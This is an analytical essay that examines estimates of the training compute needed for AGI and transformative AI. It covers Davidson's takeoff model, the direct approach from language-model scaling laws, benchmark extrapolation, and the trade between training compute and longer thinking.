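No AI in 2022 could do 20% of cognitive tasks, so the effective FLOP gap has to start above the largest training run of the time, about 3e24 FLOP. If AGI takes 1e36 FLOP, the gap must be smaller than 1e36 / 3e24, or about 11.5 orders of magnitude.

Davidson narrows this further. He thinks that a model trained with 300 times as much compute as the best AI of 2022, or about 1e27 effective FLOP, still couldn't readily do 20% of cognitive tasks. The gap must then be smaller than 9 OOMs. The same subtraction gives the limits for other requirements:

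| Training requirement | Limit on the gap if 3e24 FLOP is too little for 20% of tasks | Limit if 1e27 FLOP is too little |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1e39 | 14.5 OOMs | 12 OOMs |
| 1e36 | 11.5 OOMs | 9 OOMs |
| 1e33 | 8.5 OOMs | 6 OOMs |
| 1e31 | 6.5 OOMs | 4 OOMs |
| 1e29 | 4.5 OOMs | 2 OOMs |

At 1e36 the limits on the gap hardly matter, because Davidson considers gaps of 1 to 8 OOMs plausible, with a best guess of 4. At 1e31 the stricter limit equals his best guess, and at 1e29 it rules it out. Anyone who lowers the requirement by more than five OOMs therefore also has to assume a smaller gap.

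A low requirement also shortens takeoff because developers can cross much of the gap just by using a larger share of the world's AI chips for a single training run. Davidson estimates that in 2023 this share could still grow by three or four OOMs, but that by 2030 it could grow by only one or two. If AGI is easy to train, developers will reach the start of the gap while the share is still small. He estimates that without AI automation, crossing a gap of two OOMs would take two or three years, compared with about eight years for a gap of four.

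In his strongest case for a slow takeoff, Davidson also suggests using the gap to set a lower limit on the requirement. If 1e27 FLOP is not enough to automate 20% of tasks and the gap is four OOMs, AGI must take more than 1e31 FLOP. The only biology in this argument is whatever went into estimating the gap.

The evidence for the size of the gap is thin. GPT-3 took about 300 times as much training compute as GPT-2, and Davidson guesses that two more improvements of that size would be enough to cross the gap, which makes it about five orders of magnitude. Human brains suggest a much smaller gap. People with brains 10% larger score about five IQ points higher, so a brain ten times as large would add roughly 120 points if the trend continued. Training a network ten times as large might take 100 times the compute, or two orders of magnitude.

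A reviewer objects to this approach in *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*. The gap depends on how much the easiest tasks for AI differ from the hardest, but both of these comparisons measure improvement along a single scale. The reviewer thinks they give lower limits, so Davidson should use the largest rather than something like their average. In the reviewer's view, the most relevant evidence is that language models seem likely to master some benchmarks with four OOMs less compute than others. Tasks that AI has to learn by trial and error might add another four, for a gap of more than eight OOMs.

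With Davidson's starting point of 1e27, a gap of eight OOMs would put AGI above 1e35 FLOP, close to his own estimate. But as the reviewer acknowledges, the gap has to be that wide only if the tasks learned by trial and error have real economic value. The starting point is also Davidson's personal judgment about what a larger model could do. So the calculation is a useful argument against very low requirements, but it can't confirm 1e36.

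### Redrawing the implausible combinations

Because the inputs are random, some draws in the Monte Carlo contradict observation. Suppose a draw has a requirement of 1e29 FLOP and a gap of four OOMs, so that AI could do 20% of tasks at 1e25 FLOP. Assume, for illustration, that AI could do 1% of tasks at 1e23 FLOP, another two OOMs lower. The largest training run of 2022 used thirty times that much compute, so AI would already have been able to automate well over 1% of the economy.

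Davidson found estimates of the AI market's size between $10 billion and $100 billion, far below the $500 billion a year that automating 1% of cognitive tasks would add. He therefore rejects any draw which implies that AI can already readily automate more than 1% of the economy or more than 5% of AI research and development. He redraws the other inputs until they meet these limits, but always keeps the training requirement. In the example, the requirement stays at 1e29 and the simulation draws new gaps until it finds one below about 2.5 OOMs. This is why the median gap in the Monte Carlo falls from 4 OOMs to 3.3.

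Davidson kept the requirement because Cotra had already lowered the probability of small values. She had done so because nobody seemed close to training transformative AI, and if Davidson redrew the requirement too, he would count the same evidence twice.

This is only partly right, because Cotra and Davidson updated on different evidence. Cotra's evidence was that no training run affordable in 2020 had produced transformative AI. Her update affects only requirements below 1e27, or 1e28 after Davidson's extra order of magnitude. Davidson's evidence is that the larger runs of 2022 had not even produced AI that could do 1% of tasks. This is a much stronger statement, since AI could do 5% or 10% of the economy's cognitive work and still be far from transformative.

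For example, Cotra's update doesn't change the probability of a 1e30 requirement. But if the 1% point is again two OOMs below the 20% point, AI in 2022 would have been able to do more than 1% of tasks unless the gap was below about 3.5 OOMs. If the gap is equally likely to be between 1 and 4 OOMs or between 4 and 8, and spread evenly within each range, the chance that it is below 3.5 is about 40%. The weakness of AI in 2022 should therefore reduce the probability of a 1e30 requirement by more than half relative to a 1e36 requirement, which is compatible with any gap in the range. Davidson's rule doesn't reduce it at all, because under that rule all of the evidence counts towards a narrow gap, when some of it should count towards a higher requirement.

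The Monte Carlo therefore produces too many low requirements and short takeoffs. The error seems modest. With the same assumptions about the gap, the 1% point and Cotra's distribution (using a standard deviation of two OOMs), a full update would remove about 14% of the probability, nearly all of it below 1e34, and raise the median requirement by about 0.7 OOMs. The correlation between requirement and gap would make the change smaller, because low requirements would already tend to come with narrow gaps.

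Double counting would matter only below about 1e28, where Cotra's update had already taken effect. By the same rough reconstruction, that range holds 2% to 4% of the probability, so it would do little harm. A cleaner method would be to start from Cotra's pre-update distribution and redraw every input, including the requirement, so that each piece of evidence counts once.

### How much depends on the requirement

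To find out which inputs matter most, Davidson moved each one from its conservative to its aggressive value while holding the others at their best guesses. Epoch's code ranks the inputs by how much each one changes the length of takeoff. The training requirement ranked first and the effective FLOP gap second. The parallelisation penalty, which determines how much research speeds up when effort doubles, ranked third, and the returns to software research ranked fourth.

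An input can rank high in such a test because the model is very sensitive to it or because the model's author is very unsure about it. The requirement probably ranks high for both reasons. Its uncertainty is still the most useful to reduce first, since narrowing its range would narrow the forecast more than narrowing the range of any other input.

The method has other weaknesses, and Epoch AI itself calls the analysis "superficial". In *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, the reviewer points out that an input's effect may depend on the values of the others, so a test that always holds them at their best guesses can be misleading. For example, a forum user calculated in *Increased Parallelization Penalty, All Else Equal, Adds 5 Years to Timeline* that changing the parallelisation penalty from 0.7 to 0.1 delays full automation by five years when the other inputs are at their best-guess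 values, but by only two years when they are at their aggressive ones. The reviewer suggests averaging over the other inputs and testing inputs in pairs.

The requirement and the gap are the most important pair of inputs to test together. As the limits above show, a very low requirement can be impossible to combine with the best-guess gap, so the effect of the requirement alone is not well defined at the low end. Davidson ranks the requirement as the most important input, while the reviewer thinks the gap probably is. Because a low requirement also forces a narrow gap, some of the influence found by testing either input alone comes from the two combined.

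Davidson acknowledged that his median was high compared with some people's, and he reran the Monte Carlo with an alternative distribution for the requirement, with a median of about 1e31. This equals the median of Cotra's short-horizon hypothesis, though Davidson doesn't say how he constructed the alternative. The table compares the results, with takeoff measured in years from 20% to 100% automation.

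| Percentile | Full automation, median requirement 1e36 | Full automation, median requirement 1e31 | Takeoff, median requirement 1e36 | Takeoff, median requirement 1e31 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 2029.6 | 2027.0 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| 20% | 2032.7 | 2028.6 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| 50% | 2043.3 | 2033.7 | 2.9 | 1.7 |
| 80% | 2070.3 | 2044.1 | 7.6 | 3.9 |
| 90% | 2100 or later | 2054.9 | 12.5 | 6.1 |

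Lowering the median by five orders of magnitude brings the median date forward by nearly ten years and shortens the median takeoff by about 40%. The 80th-percentile date moves forward by 26 years, but the 10th-percentile date moves by less than three, because the earliest runs in the original distribution already have low requirements. Interpolating between the percentiles gives about an 11% chance of full automation before 2030 with the original distribution and 28% with the alternative.

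(*Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, on Epoch's site for the model, gives medians of 2045 and 3.6 years for the main Monte Carlo. These may come from a different version of the analysis, and the differences are small compared with the effect of changing the distribution.)

Davidson's personal forecasts change similarly. He adjusts the Monte Carlo by hand, mainly to allow for sudden jumps in AI ability and for delays in developing and deploying AI. With a median requirement of 1e36, he puts a little over 20% on a takeoff of less than a year and 50% on less than three years. In *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff*, he gives about 40% and 70% for a median of 1e31. He found it hard to get the model to produce a takeoff of more than ten years unless the requirement was at least 1e38.

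In his best-guess runs, Davidson tried three values for the requirement and widened the gap for higher values, because he expects the two to rise together. He compared the resulting dates with those from the biological anchors method, which doesn't include any speed-up from AI automation.

| Training requirement | Effective FLOP gap | Compute at which AI can do 20% of tasks | Transformative AI, biological anchors | Full automation, Davidson's model |
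| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1e33 | 3 OOMs | 1e30 | 2043 | 2038 |
| 1e36 | 4 OOMs | 1e32 | 2050 | 2044 |
| 1e39 | 6 OOMs | 1e33 | 2062 | 2050 |

In the last row, Davidson gives the difference between the two dates as eight years, but 2062 and 2050 are twelve years apart. If the error is in his model's date, that date should be 2054.

With the dates as printed, changing the requirement by six OOMs moves full automation by 12 years, or two years per OOM. The two Monte Carlo runs give almost the same rate, 9.6 years for five OOMs. At this rate, correcting for redrawing would delay the median date by about a year, and an error of one or two OOMs in the step from transformative AI to AGI would shift it by two to four years.

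However, the best-guess runs understate the effect of the requirement alone, because the gap changes with it. With a wider gap, AI can do 20% of tasks at a lower level of compute, so it starts to speed up research sooner. If the requirement stays the same, widening the gap therefore makes takeoff longer but full automation earlier. In Davidson's experiments with the model, narrowing the gap enough to shorten takeoff by two years delayed full automation by three years. The wide gap in the 1e39 run makes its date earlier and the narrow gap in the 1e33 run makes its date later, so the two dates are closer together than they would be with a fixed gap of four OOMs.

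Davidson compares his median date of 2043 with 2053 from the biological anchors method, which uses the same distribution for the requirement but leaves out the speed-up from partial automation and assumes slower growth in spending. The ten-year difference is about the same as the effect of lowering the median requirement by five orders of magnitude in his model.

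## Estimating the requirement from language-model scaling laws

Cotra considered forecasting transformative AI without any biology, by judging how capable AI systems are, measuring how fast they are improving and extending the trend. She set this idea aside because nobody could say exactly what the trend should measure. Barnett and Besiroglu (2023), two researchers at Epoch AI, proposed measuring how well a language model predicts text. *Scaling transformative autoregressive models* uses that measure to estimate the compute needed for transformative AI. Matthew Barnett calls this the direct approach because it works from the measured behaviour of language models rather than from figures about brains or evolution.

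The method assumes that "indistinguishability implies competence". Suppose an expert can't tell a model's scientific papers from those of human scientists. Any flaw in the model's reasoning that showed up in its papers would help the expert tell them apart, so the model must be about as competent as the scientists. Alan Turing's imitation game, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation, relies on the same assumption.

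Barnett and Besiroglu measure indistinguishability by k-performance, the average number of tokens an expert must read before reliably spotting the model. A token is a word or part of a word, and 1,000 tokens are about 750 words. In their chess example, each move counts as one token, and a grandmaster needs 250 moves to tell a program from another grandmaster. Most games end sooner, so the program probably plays at grandmaster level or better.

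### From compute to prediction error

Developers train a language model by making it predict the next token of a text, over and over. The model gives a probability to every possible next token. Its prediction error, or loss, is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind measured how the loss falls as models grow, while they were developing a language model called Chinchilla. They fitted this scaling law:

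L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the error that remains however large the model gets, because nobody can know exactly which word a writer will choose next. The other two terms add up to the excess error, which measures how far the model's predictions are from the real patterns in human text (the Kullback–Leibler divergence).

Hoffmann's published constants are A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. Training takes about 6 × N × D FLOP. For any compute budget C, one split between model size and data gives the lowest error, and at that split the two terms combine into one:

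excess error = 1,071 × C^(−0.1535)

The exponent is αβ/(α+β), so ten times as much compute reduces the excess error by only about 30%. Chinchilla's training run used about 6e23 FLOP, for which the formula gives an excess error of 0.24.

### From prediction error to passage length

Now imagine an ideal judge who knows exactly how likely a human and the model each are to write any given token. The judge starts out undecided and reads until 90% sure who wrote the text. That means reaching odds of 9 to 1, or about 2.2 on a logarithmic scale (ln 9). Because a judge who stops at 90% is wrong one time in ten, the average movement towards the truth is 0.9 × 2.2 − 0.1 × 2.2, or 1.76. Each token moves the judge by the excess error on average, so

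tokens an ideal judge needs = 1.76 / excess error

For Chinchilla this comes to about seven tokens. People need many more, because they miss most of the evidence. Someone looking at a computer-generated picture might notice a strange artifact, but won't notice that a single pixel has an improbable colour. Barnett and Besiroglu therefore multiply the ideal judge's number by a constant, the slowdown factor s. Writing k for the length of passage that the human judge needs, and solving for compute, gives

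C = (1,071 × k / (1.76 × s))^6.51

The exponent of 6.51 is 1/0.1535, and makes the result extremely sensitive to both inputs. Doubling the passage length multiplies the required compute by about 90, and a tenfold increase multiplies it by about three million. In Cotra's formula, a tenfold longer horizon multiplies the compute by only ten, though a horizon is not a length of text.

### Two task lengths

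Epoch AI chose writing a scientific paper as the reference task because it expects AI that can do scientific work to be transformative. An average paper has about 5,600 tokens, but Epoch AI's staff guessed that the required length is probably somewhat greater, between 2,000 and 222,000 tokens, which implies a median of about 21,000. Their median guess for the slowdown factor is 53.

For the average paper, 1,071 × 5,600 / (1.76 × 53) is about 64,000, and raising that to the power 6.51 gives about 2e31 FLOP. The same steps give about 1e35 FLOP for 21,000 tokens. The table also includes other values of the slowdown factor.

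| Slowdown factor | 5,600 tokens | 21,000 tokens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (ideal judge) | 4e42 FLOP | 2e46 FLOP |
| 10 | 1e36 FLOP | 6e39 FLOP |
| 53 | 2e31 FLOP | 1e35 FLOP |
| 250 | 9e26 FLOP | 5e30 FLOP |

(Epoch AI's page on the interactive model prints A as 306, probably by mistake. Using that value would lower every figure in the table by a factor of about 2.3.)

Replacing the ideal judge with a human who is 53 times slower lowers the requirement by 11 orders of magnitude. The factor of 53 comes from an internal poll, and Epoch AI calls it perhaps the most subjective input in the model. Barnett and Besiroglu propose measuring it with an experiment in which volunteers read a text one word at a time and signal when they are 90% sure whether a person or a model wrote it. The experiment would reward speed and accurate confidence. The researchers would then compare the volunteers with the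 ideal judge, whose performance they can calculate.

### The distribution and why it is an upper bound

Barnett and Besiroglu draw both the passage length and the slowdown factor from wide distributions based on estimates from Epoch staff. They present the resulting requirement as a chart, but a rough reconstruction from their inputs gives a median of about 1e35 FLOP and a standard deviation of about seven OOMs, so the middle 80% runs from about 1e26 to 1e44. Barnett criticised Cotra's estimate as uninformative because it covered more than 20 OOMs, but his own inputs give a range of 18 OOMs for the middle 80% alone. He expects experiments to narrow the range.

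About 7% of this distribution lies below 1e25 FLOP, which developers had already reached without producing transformative AI. Barnett and Besiroglu treat past training runs as chances for transformative AI to have appeared, with larger runs having a better chance, and update on the fact that it did not. This lowers the probability of values below 1e25 and somewhat above it, avoiding the implausible jump that would result from cutting off everything below 1e25.

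Barnett and Besiroglu treat the result as an upper bound because a model can do a task competently without being indistinguishable from a human. A Go program can beat every human while playing moves that no human would choose. Developers may also find a way to produce good reasoning that takes less compute than imitating human text almost perfectly. The bound is "soft" because an error in the inputs or the scaling law could still put the true requirement above it.

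In a later version of the model, Epoch AI estimates that the bound is at most a few OOMs too high, provided that deep learning models that predict text one token at a time remain the dominant approach. It therefore moves the whole distribution towards 1e25, multiplying each value's distance from 1e25 in OOMs by 5/7. This lowers a requirement of 1e35 to about 1e32 and one of 1e40 to about 5e35. Epoch AI doesn't derive the 5/7, so this correction is also a judgment.

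In *A proposed method for forecasting transformative AI*, Barnett puts a "reasonable hard upper bound" at about 1e40 FLOP and his central estimate between 1e30 and 1e35, both with 2022 algorithms. He explains how to get such estimates from a chart of passage length against compute. He suggests a slowdown factor between 10 and 50 for readers who think Chinchilla can write coherently at the length of a tweet but not of a short blog post. With those factors, the formula gives between 3e31 and 1e36 FLOP for an average scientific paper. His upper bound is close to the table's figure for 21,000 tokens and a slowdown of 10.

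Barnett's range of 1e30 to 1e35 FLOP needs two adjustments before it can be compared with Davidson's 1e36. Barnett counts in 2022 algorithms and Davidson in 2020 algorithms, so at software progress of 3x a year, the range becomes about 1e31 to 1e36. Barnett also estimates the requirement for transformative AI, and Davidson added an OOM to get from there to AGI, which raises the range to 1e32 to 1e37. Davidson's 1e36 is in the upper part of this range. The direct approach therefore gives some support to an estimate a little below Davidson's, though almost any estimate in the range would fit it equally well. One commenter on Barnett's post entered 1e30 and 1e35 in Davidson's simulation and got dates from 2029 to 2044.

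### Counting GPT-sized jumps

A simpler method is to guess how many more improvements AGI would take, each as large as the jump in capability between past generations of OpenAI's GPT models. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, OpenAI increased the compute used for pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, a millionfold from GPT-1 to GPT-4, or about 100-fold per generation. GPT-4 used roughly 2e25 FLOP, so two more 100-fold increases would put the requirement at 2e29 FLOP and five more at 2e35.

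The forecast depends on the number of jumps, and the only evidence for that number is people's impressions of how much better each generation was. The size of a jump is also unclear. If GPT-4 also benefited from better algorithms, its effective compute may have been closer to 1,000 times GPT-3's, and two more jumps of that size would reach 2e31 FLOP. Davidson used this method more cautiously, to estimate the effective FLOP gap.

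The method implied that another 100-fold increase would bring another improvement as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. OpenAI has since tested only part of this with GPT-4.5, released in February 2025. It used about ten times as much pre-training compute as GPT-4, which is half of a 100-fold increase on a log scale. Many people found it disappointing, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, and its release seemed to confirm earlier headlines that scaling was dead. OpenAI later retired it. However, GPT-4.5 did much better than GPT-4 at fixing real software bugs, and the result of a tenfold increase is weak evidence about the effect of a 100-fold one.

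OpenAI then changed its approach, developing its reasoning models and GPT-5 by training pre-trained models further with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and learns from whether it succeeds. GPT-5 was not another 100-fold increase in pre-training compute, so forecasters can no longer infer a model's training compute from its generation number. They can still count orders of magnitude, but they can't use the next GPT to check how much each jump improves capabilities.

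### Projecting when benchmarks saturate

Other forecasters have used benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. In *Extrapolating GPT-N performance* (2020), Lukas Finnveden took OpenAI's results for eight models of different sizes, up to GPT-3, on 11 categories of tasks such as translation, reading comprehension and arithmetic. He plotted the scores against each model's prediction error, extended the curves, and used an earlier scaling law to estimate how much compute a model would need to reach each level of error.

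Finnveden concluded that reaching scores close to the maximum would take at least three OOMs more compute than GPT-3, costing about $1 billion. He thought developers would more likely than not get there after five or six OOMs, costing $100 billion to $1 trillion. At his price of 2.4e17 FLOP per dollar, these costs correspond to about 2e26 FLOP and 2e28 to 2e29 FLOP. He thought better software might save an OOM.

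He did not expect a model with near-perfect scores to be AGI. He thought it could automate customer service, scheduling and much of a research assistant's work, but probably not most human economic activity. To estimate the compute needed for human-level AI, he used Cotra's horizon length. A task such as learning a new skill might have a horizon 100,000 times longer than GPT-3's single token, so it would take 100,000 times as much compute for a model of the same size. Multiplying 2e28 to 2e29 FLOP by this factor gives 2e33 to 2e34 FLOP, not far below Cotra's medium-horizon median of 3e34. The closeness of the two estimates is weaker evidence than it appears, because the factor of 100,000 also comes from her framework.

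Epoch AI's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2023) tested this kind of projection on 36 model sizes across 11 architectures. The researchers fitted an S-shaped curve to the results of the smaller models and checked its predictions for the largest ones. One order of magnitude ahead, the average error for a whole benchmark was six percentage points. Individual tasks were harder to predict, especially when models improved suddenly. The researchers projected that models would exceed human-level performance on BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, at about 6e25 FLOP, with a 90% chance by 5e26.

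These projections forecast test scores well. GPT-4's average on the four of Finnveden's benchmarks it was tested on was close to his trend. On BIG-Bench's hardest tasks, leading models passed 80%, which Epoch AI treated as human level, within a year of Epoch AI's forecast. These models were trained with 1e25 to 1e26 FLOP and still could not do most jobs. Finnveden had warned that benchmarks of the time didn't test long-term planning or original scientific ideas. Researchers also tend to replace a benchmark once models do well on it, so the compute needed to saturate current benchmarks keeps rising. Saturation is therefore better evidence for a lower limit on the training requirement than for the requirement itself.

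### Extending the law by 11 orders of magnitude

Using the scaling law at 1e35 assumes that it holds for 11 OOMs beyond Chinchilla's training run, down to an excess error about a fiftieth of Chinchilla's. Over that range, a small error in the law has large effects. Epoch AI gives α and β a standard deviation of 0.05 each. If both are one standard deviation higher, with Chinchilla's excess error held fixed, the requirement for 21,000 tokens falls from 1e35 to 3e33. If both are one standard deviation lower, it rises to 2e37.

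Barnett acknowledges the problem and points out that Cotra also extrapolates scaling laws over many OOMs. He and Besiroglu add that researchers have found similar laws for images and other kinds of data, and for reinforcement learning, which makes a sudden break less likely. But the constants they use come from models trained on internet text. Barnett says he wouldn't put too much trust in them, and that a law fitted to scientific text might differ.

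At 2e31 FLOP, the formula's best split between model size and data also calls for about 4e16 training tokens. Finnveden estimated that Common Crawl, the largest public collection of web text, held a little over 1e12 tokens, and that Google's index might hold 10 to 100 times more. Developers would need hundreds of times more text than even the high estimate for Google's index. The shortage doesn't undermine the formula as a measure of how hard the task would be with 2022 algorithms, but nobody could carry out the training run it describes using existing human text. Reaching the same ability would require other data or methods that learn more from each token.

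### Does imitating the text mean doing the job?

Scientists do more than write papers, and Barnett accounts for this by treating the paper as the end product of research. If experts find a model's papers good and free of fraud, he argues, the process behind them must have included sound hypotheses, experiments and data. This argument works for tasks where someone can check the paper's claims against the world. But a model that only produces text can't run an experiment, and an expert who reads a plausible account of one can't always tell whether it happened.

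The slowdown factor makes this problem worse. Being indistinguishable to an ideal judge strongly suggests competence, because a flaw that changed the text would eventually reveal the model. A human judge with a slowdown of 53 misses about 98% of the evidence, which could include errors in the reasoning. Barnett and Besiroglu partly answer this by allowing the judge tools and unlimited time, but these would reduce the slowdown factor and steeply raise the requirement. At 21,000 tokens, reducing the slowdown from 53 to 10 adds nearly five OOMs to the requirement.

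A commenter on Barnett's post objects that important papers go beyond all earlier ones, so a model that imitates existing papers might only learn to restate what scientists already know. Barnett replies that he is trying to measure how hard it is to train a model to think reliably over long passages, and that language models already write things that are not in their training data. His reply is persuasive for ordinary work, such as most programming or routine analysis, but less persuasive for original research, which AGI would also have to do.

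The choice of passage length is just as uncertain. Going from the average paper to Epoch AI's median length adds almost four OOMs, and nobody has shown which of the two is closer to what transformative AI requires. A paper's length is also a poor measure of the thinking behind it, since a short equation can take years of work. Barnett and Besiroglu suggest testing the method on games such as tic-tac-toe, chess and Go by comparing the compute it predicts for human-level play with the compute developers used. Such tests would show whether the method works at all, but not which length is right for a scientist's job.

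### Reinforcement learning and prediction error

The direct approach and Finnveden's projections both use prediction error as a proxy for ability. This was reasonable while developers improved models mainly by pre-training them on more text. Since 2024, much of the progress has come from reinforcement learning, which doesn't aim to make a model better at predicting human text. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) describes this as capability improvements decoupling from the scale of pre-training.

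Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines many benchmark scores, and in data running to late 2025 the best score grew about 90% faster after April 2024 than before. METR's measure of the length of tasks that AI can complete also began to grow about 40% faster in October 2024. Epoch AI notes that the speed-up roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models and a new focus on reinforcement learning. Pre-training grew little over the same period, so it is unlikely to explain the speed-up, though the timing doesn't prove what did. Reasoning models also think for longer before they answer, which accounts for some of the improvement.

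This weakens the link between the formula and a model's ability, but it fits Barnett and Besiroglu's reading of their result as an upper bound. Reinforcement learning can make a model better at a task while making its writing less like a person's. By the formula, such a model would be no closer to transformative AI, even though it could do more. The true requirement is therefore probably lower than the formula's estimate for tasks where reinforcement learning works well.

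Epoch AI cautions that the speed-up may not apply to all tasks. Most of its measures come from programming and mathematics, which suit reinforcement learning because a computer can check the answers. Tasks whose results are harder to verify may not have improved as quickly. This matters more for AGI than for transformative AI, since AGI also has to do the tasks that are hardest to check. A model might become an excellent programmer with far less compute than the direct approach implies and still need close to the full amount to match a good manager or historian.

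Reinforcement learning on long tasks also brings back the problem that Cotra tried to capture with horizon length. A model that writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning and then learns only whether its answer was right gets at most one bit of information from the attempt. Reinforcement learning can reduce the pre-training needed for a skill only if the model already succeeds some of the time, so pre-training compute still affects what reinforcement learning can achieve. Within families of models trained by the same methods, such as Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, the length of tasks they can complete still rises steadily with training compute.

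## Trading training compute for longer thinking

A developer can improve an AI's results without further training by using more compute each time the AI runs. The model might write many answers for a second program to choose from, or work through a long chain of reasoning before it answers. Forecasters call this letting the model think for longer, even when the extra work happens in parallel. If enough thinking can make up for a smaller training run, AI could automate every cognitive task before anyone completes a run as large as the training requirement.

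The trade leaves the requirement unchanged, because Davidson defines AGI as AI that can perform every task without it. It does reduce the size of the training run at which full automation becomes possible, and he guesses the reduction could be one to three orders of magnitude, possibly more.

### Ten trillion AGIs

The trade is possible because training an AGI takes far more compute than running one. The hardware for a 1e36 FLOP training run lasting 1e7 seconds could then run about 10 trillion AGIs at 1e16 FLOP/s each. Davidson compares this with the tens of thousands of people who work on software for the most advanced AI. He concludes that developers might get the output of a billion AGIs long before they could train one with 1e36 FLOP.

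Davidson's example, in a footnote on Open Philanthropy's site, is a training run of 1e34 FLOP. Over the same 1e7 seconds, this run needs 1e27 FLOP/s, which would be enough to run 100 billion AGIs. But the developers have only a weaker model, which Davidson supposes needs 100 times as much compute to do the same work, so the hardware yields the output of one billion AGIs. The developers have used two OOMs less compute for training and two OOMs more at runtime.

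About one billion AGIs would be enough to replace the world's workers. An AGI can run all 8,760 hours of the year, while a full-time worker works about 2,000. A billion AGIs would therefore supply as many hours as 4.4 billion full-time workers, which is more than the world's workforce.

A footnote in the full *Takeoff speeds report* gives a much lower estimate, that by the time someone trains AGI, the world will be "not too far off" being able to run one billion copies. With the inputs above, that is right for a training requirement of around 1e32 FLOP, but 10,000 times too low for 1e36. If developers could run only a billion AGIs, they would need all of them to replace human workers and would have no compute left for longer thinking.

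### How far the training run can shrink

Shrinking the training run has two costs. The developers own less hardware, so they can run fewer copies, and each copy needs more compute to do the same work. If s is the number of OOMs saved in training, and r is the number of OOMs of extra runtime compute needed for each OOM saved, then

AGI-equivalents = 1e13 / 10^(s × (1 + r))

In Davidson's 1e34 example, r is 1. He also suggests that 100 times as much thinking could make up for a training run 10 times too small, which is closer to r = 2. The table shows both cases. The prices assume that the training run costs $1 trillion, about the most Davidson expects anyone to spend, and that renting the same hardware costs as much for running the model as for training it.

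| Training run | AGI-equivalents, r = 1 | Cost per AGI-hour, r = 1 | AGI-equivalents, r = 2 | Cost per AGI-hour, r = 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1e36 FLOP | 10 trillion | $0.00004 | 10 trillion | $0.00004 |
| 1e35 FLOP | 100 billion | $0.004 | 10 billion | $0.04 |
| 1e34 FLOP | 1 billion | $0.36 | 10 million | $36 |
| 1e33 FLOP | 10 million | $36 | 10,000 | $36,000 |

If full automation takes a billion AGI-equivalents, the training run can shrink by 2 OOMs when r is 1 and by 1.3 when r is 2. Davidson expects the largest training run to use about 10% of the world's AI compute, so using all of it would allow ten times as many copies and a slightly larger reduction of 2.5 OOMs at r = 1. His range of one to three OOMs is therefore reasonable for a requirement of 1e36.

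Automating AI research would take far fewer copies, because few people do it. With r = 1, even a run of 1e33 FLOP would leave enough compute to run 10 million AGI-equivalents, hundreds of times the number of human researchers. The trade could speed up AI development well before it lets AI replace all other cognitive workers.

The saving also depends on the requirement. With r = 1 and 1e16 FLOP/s per AGI, it is half the number of OOMs by which the requirement exceeds 1e32. A requirement of 1e39 could fall by 3.5 OOMs, but one of 1e32 or less could not fall at all, because the hardware would run too few copies to begin with. Longer thinking therefore lowers the high estimates but not the low ones, so a forecaster shouldn't allow for it by moving the whole distribution down by two OOMs. The trade gives no reason to lower Davidson's alternative median of 1e31.

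### What the exchange rate might be

Davidson's main evidence came from OpenAI researchers, who had a model generate 100 solutions to each maths problem and then chose the best. This improved the results as much as making the model 30 times larger. He also cites Jones's 2021 work on board games, the program-writing systems AlphaCode and Codex, and WebGPT, which answers questions with the help of web searches. He takes these results to show that longer thinking often has the same effect as several more orders of magnitude of training compute.

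The tradeoff in the maths result is more favourable than it first looks, because a model 30 times larger also takes about 30 times as much compute to run. Generating 100 answers with the small model therefore takes only about three times as much compute as generating one with the large model, or about seven times as much if judging an answer takes as much compute as writing it. Training the larger model takes 30 times as much compute on the same amount of data, and 900 times as much if the data grows in proportion to the model. So less than one OOM of runtime compute replaced between 1.5 and 3 OOMs of training compute, and r was below 0.6.

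However, maths problems suit this method unusually well, because each has a definite answer and a program can compare 100 short solutions with little compute. The result also covers only the gain from the first 100 answers, so it is weak evidence of how much the next 10,000 would add.

Developers can trade training compute for compute at run time, or the reverse, in several ways. Epoch AI's *Train once, deploy many* lists Monte Carlo tree search, in which a program explores possible decisions while it runs, so training doesn't have to produce a perfect decision-maker. It also lists overtraining, or training a model on more data than would be efficient for its size, which uses more compute in training but less each time the model runs.

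Since 2024 developers' main products have included reasoning models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps before answering. Progress has been faster since these models appeared, as one would expect if longer thinking can replace some training, and this makes Davidson's 2023 argument more convincing. But the faster progress doesn't show how much training compute a given amount of thinking replaces, because developers also trained these models with a great deal of reinforcement learning, which itself uses training compute. Measuring this would require training models of several sizes in the same way, letting each think for different lengths of time, and finding the combinations that perform equally well.

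Reinforcement learning may also have changed the rate, because a model that has practised long chains of reasoning should get more out of extra thinking than one that has only learned to predict text. The reviewer of Davidson's report anticipated something like this in *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*. The reviewer called chain of thought, in which a model writes out its reasoning step by step, a qualitative advance over ordinary language models, and added that another such trick might take AI the rest of the way within a few years.

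### Where the trade stops

In a draft passage quoted by the reviewer, Davidson writes that experiments typically suggest the trade works for at least a few OOMs, "but no more without additional tricks", while the theoretical argument seems to support continuing it more or less indefinitely. The reviewer sees no conflict between the experiments and the theory, and offers a theoretical model in which the trade works for no more than about three OOMs.

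How far longer thinking can replace training compute might depend on how well someone can check the work. Suppose a task has 100 steps and the model gets each step right 90% of the time. If a checker can judge only the finished task, the model needs about 38,000 attempts on average to succeed once. If the checker can judge every step, the model needs about 111 steps in total, 11% more than a perfect model. Now suppose that a smaller training run lowers the success rate to 80% per step. The model then needs about five billion attempts if only the finished task is checked, but 125 steps if every step is checked. Longer thinking could therefore keep replacing training compute for a long time if the steps can be checked reliably, but the trade soon becomes impractical if they can't.

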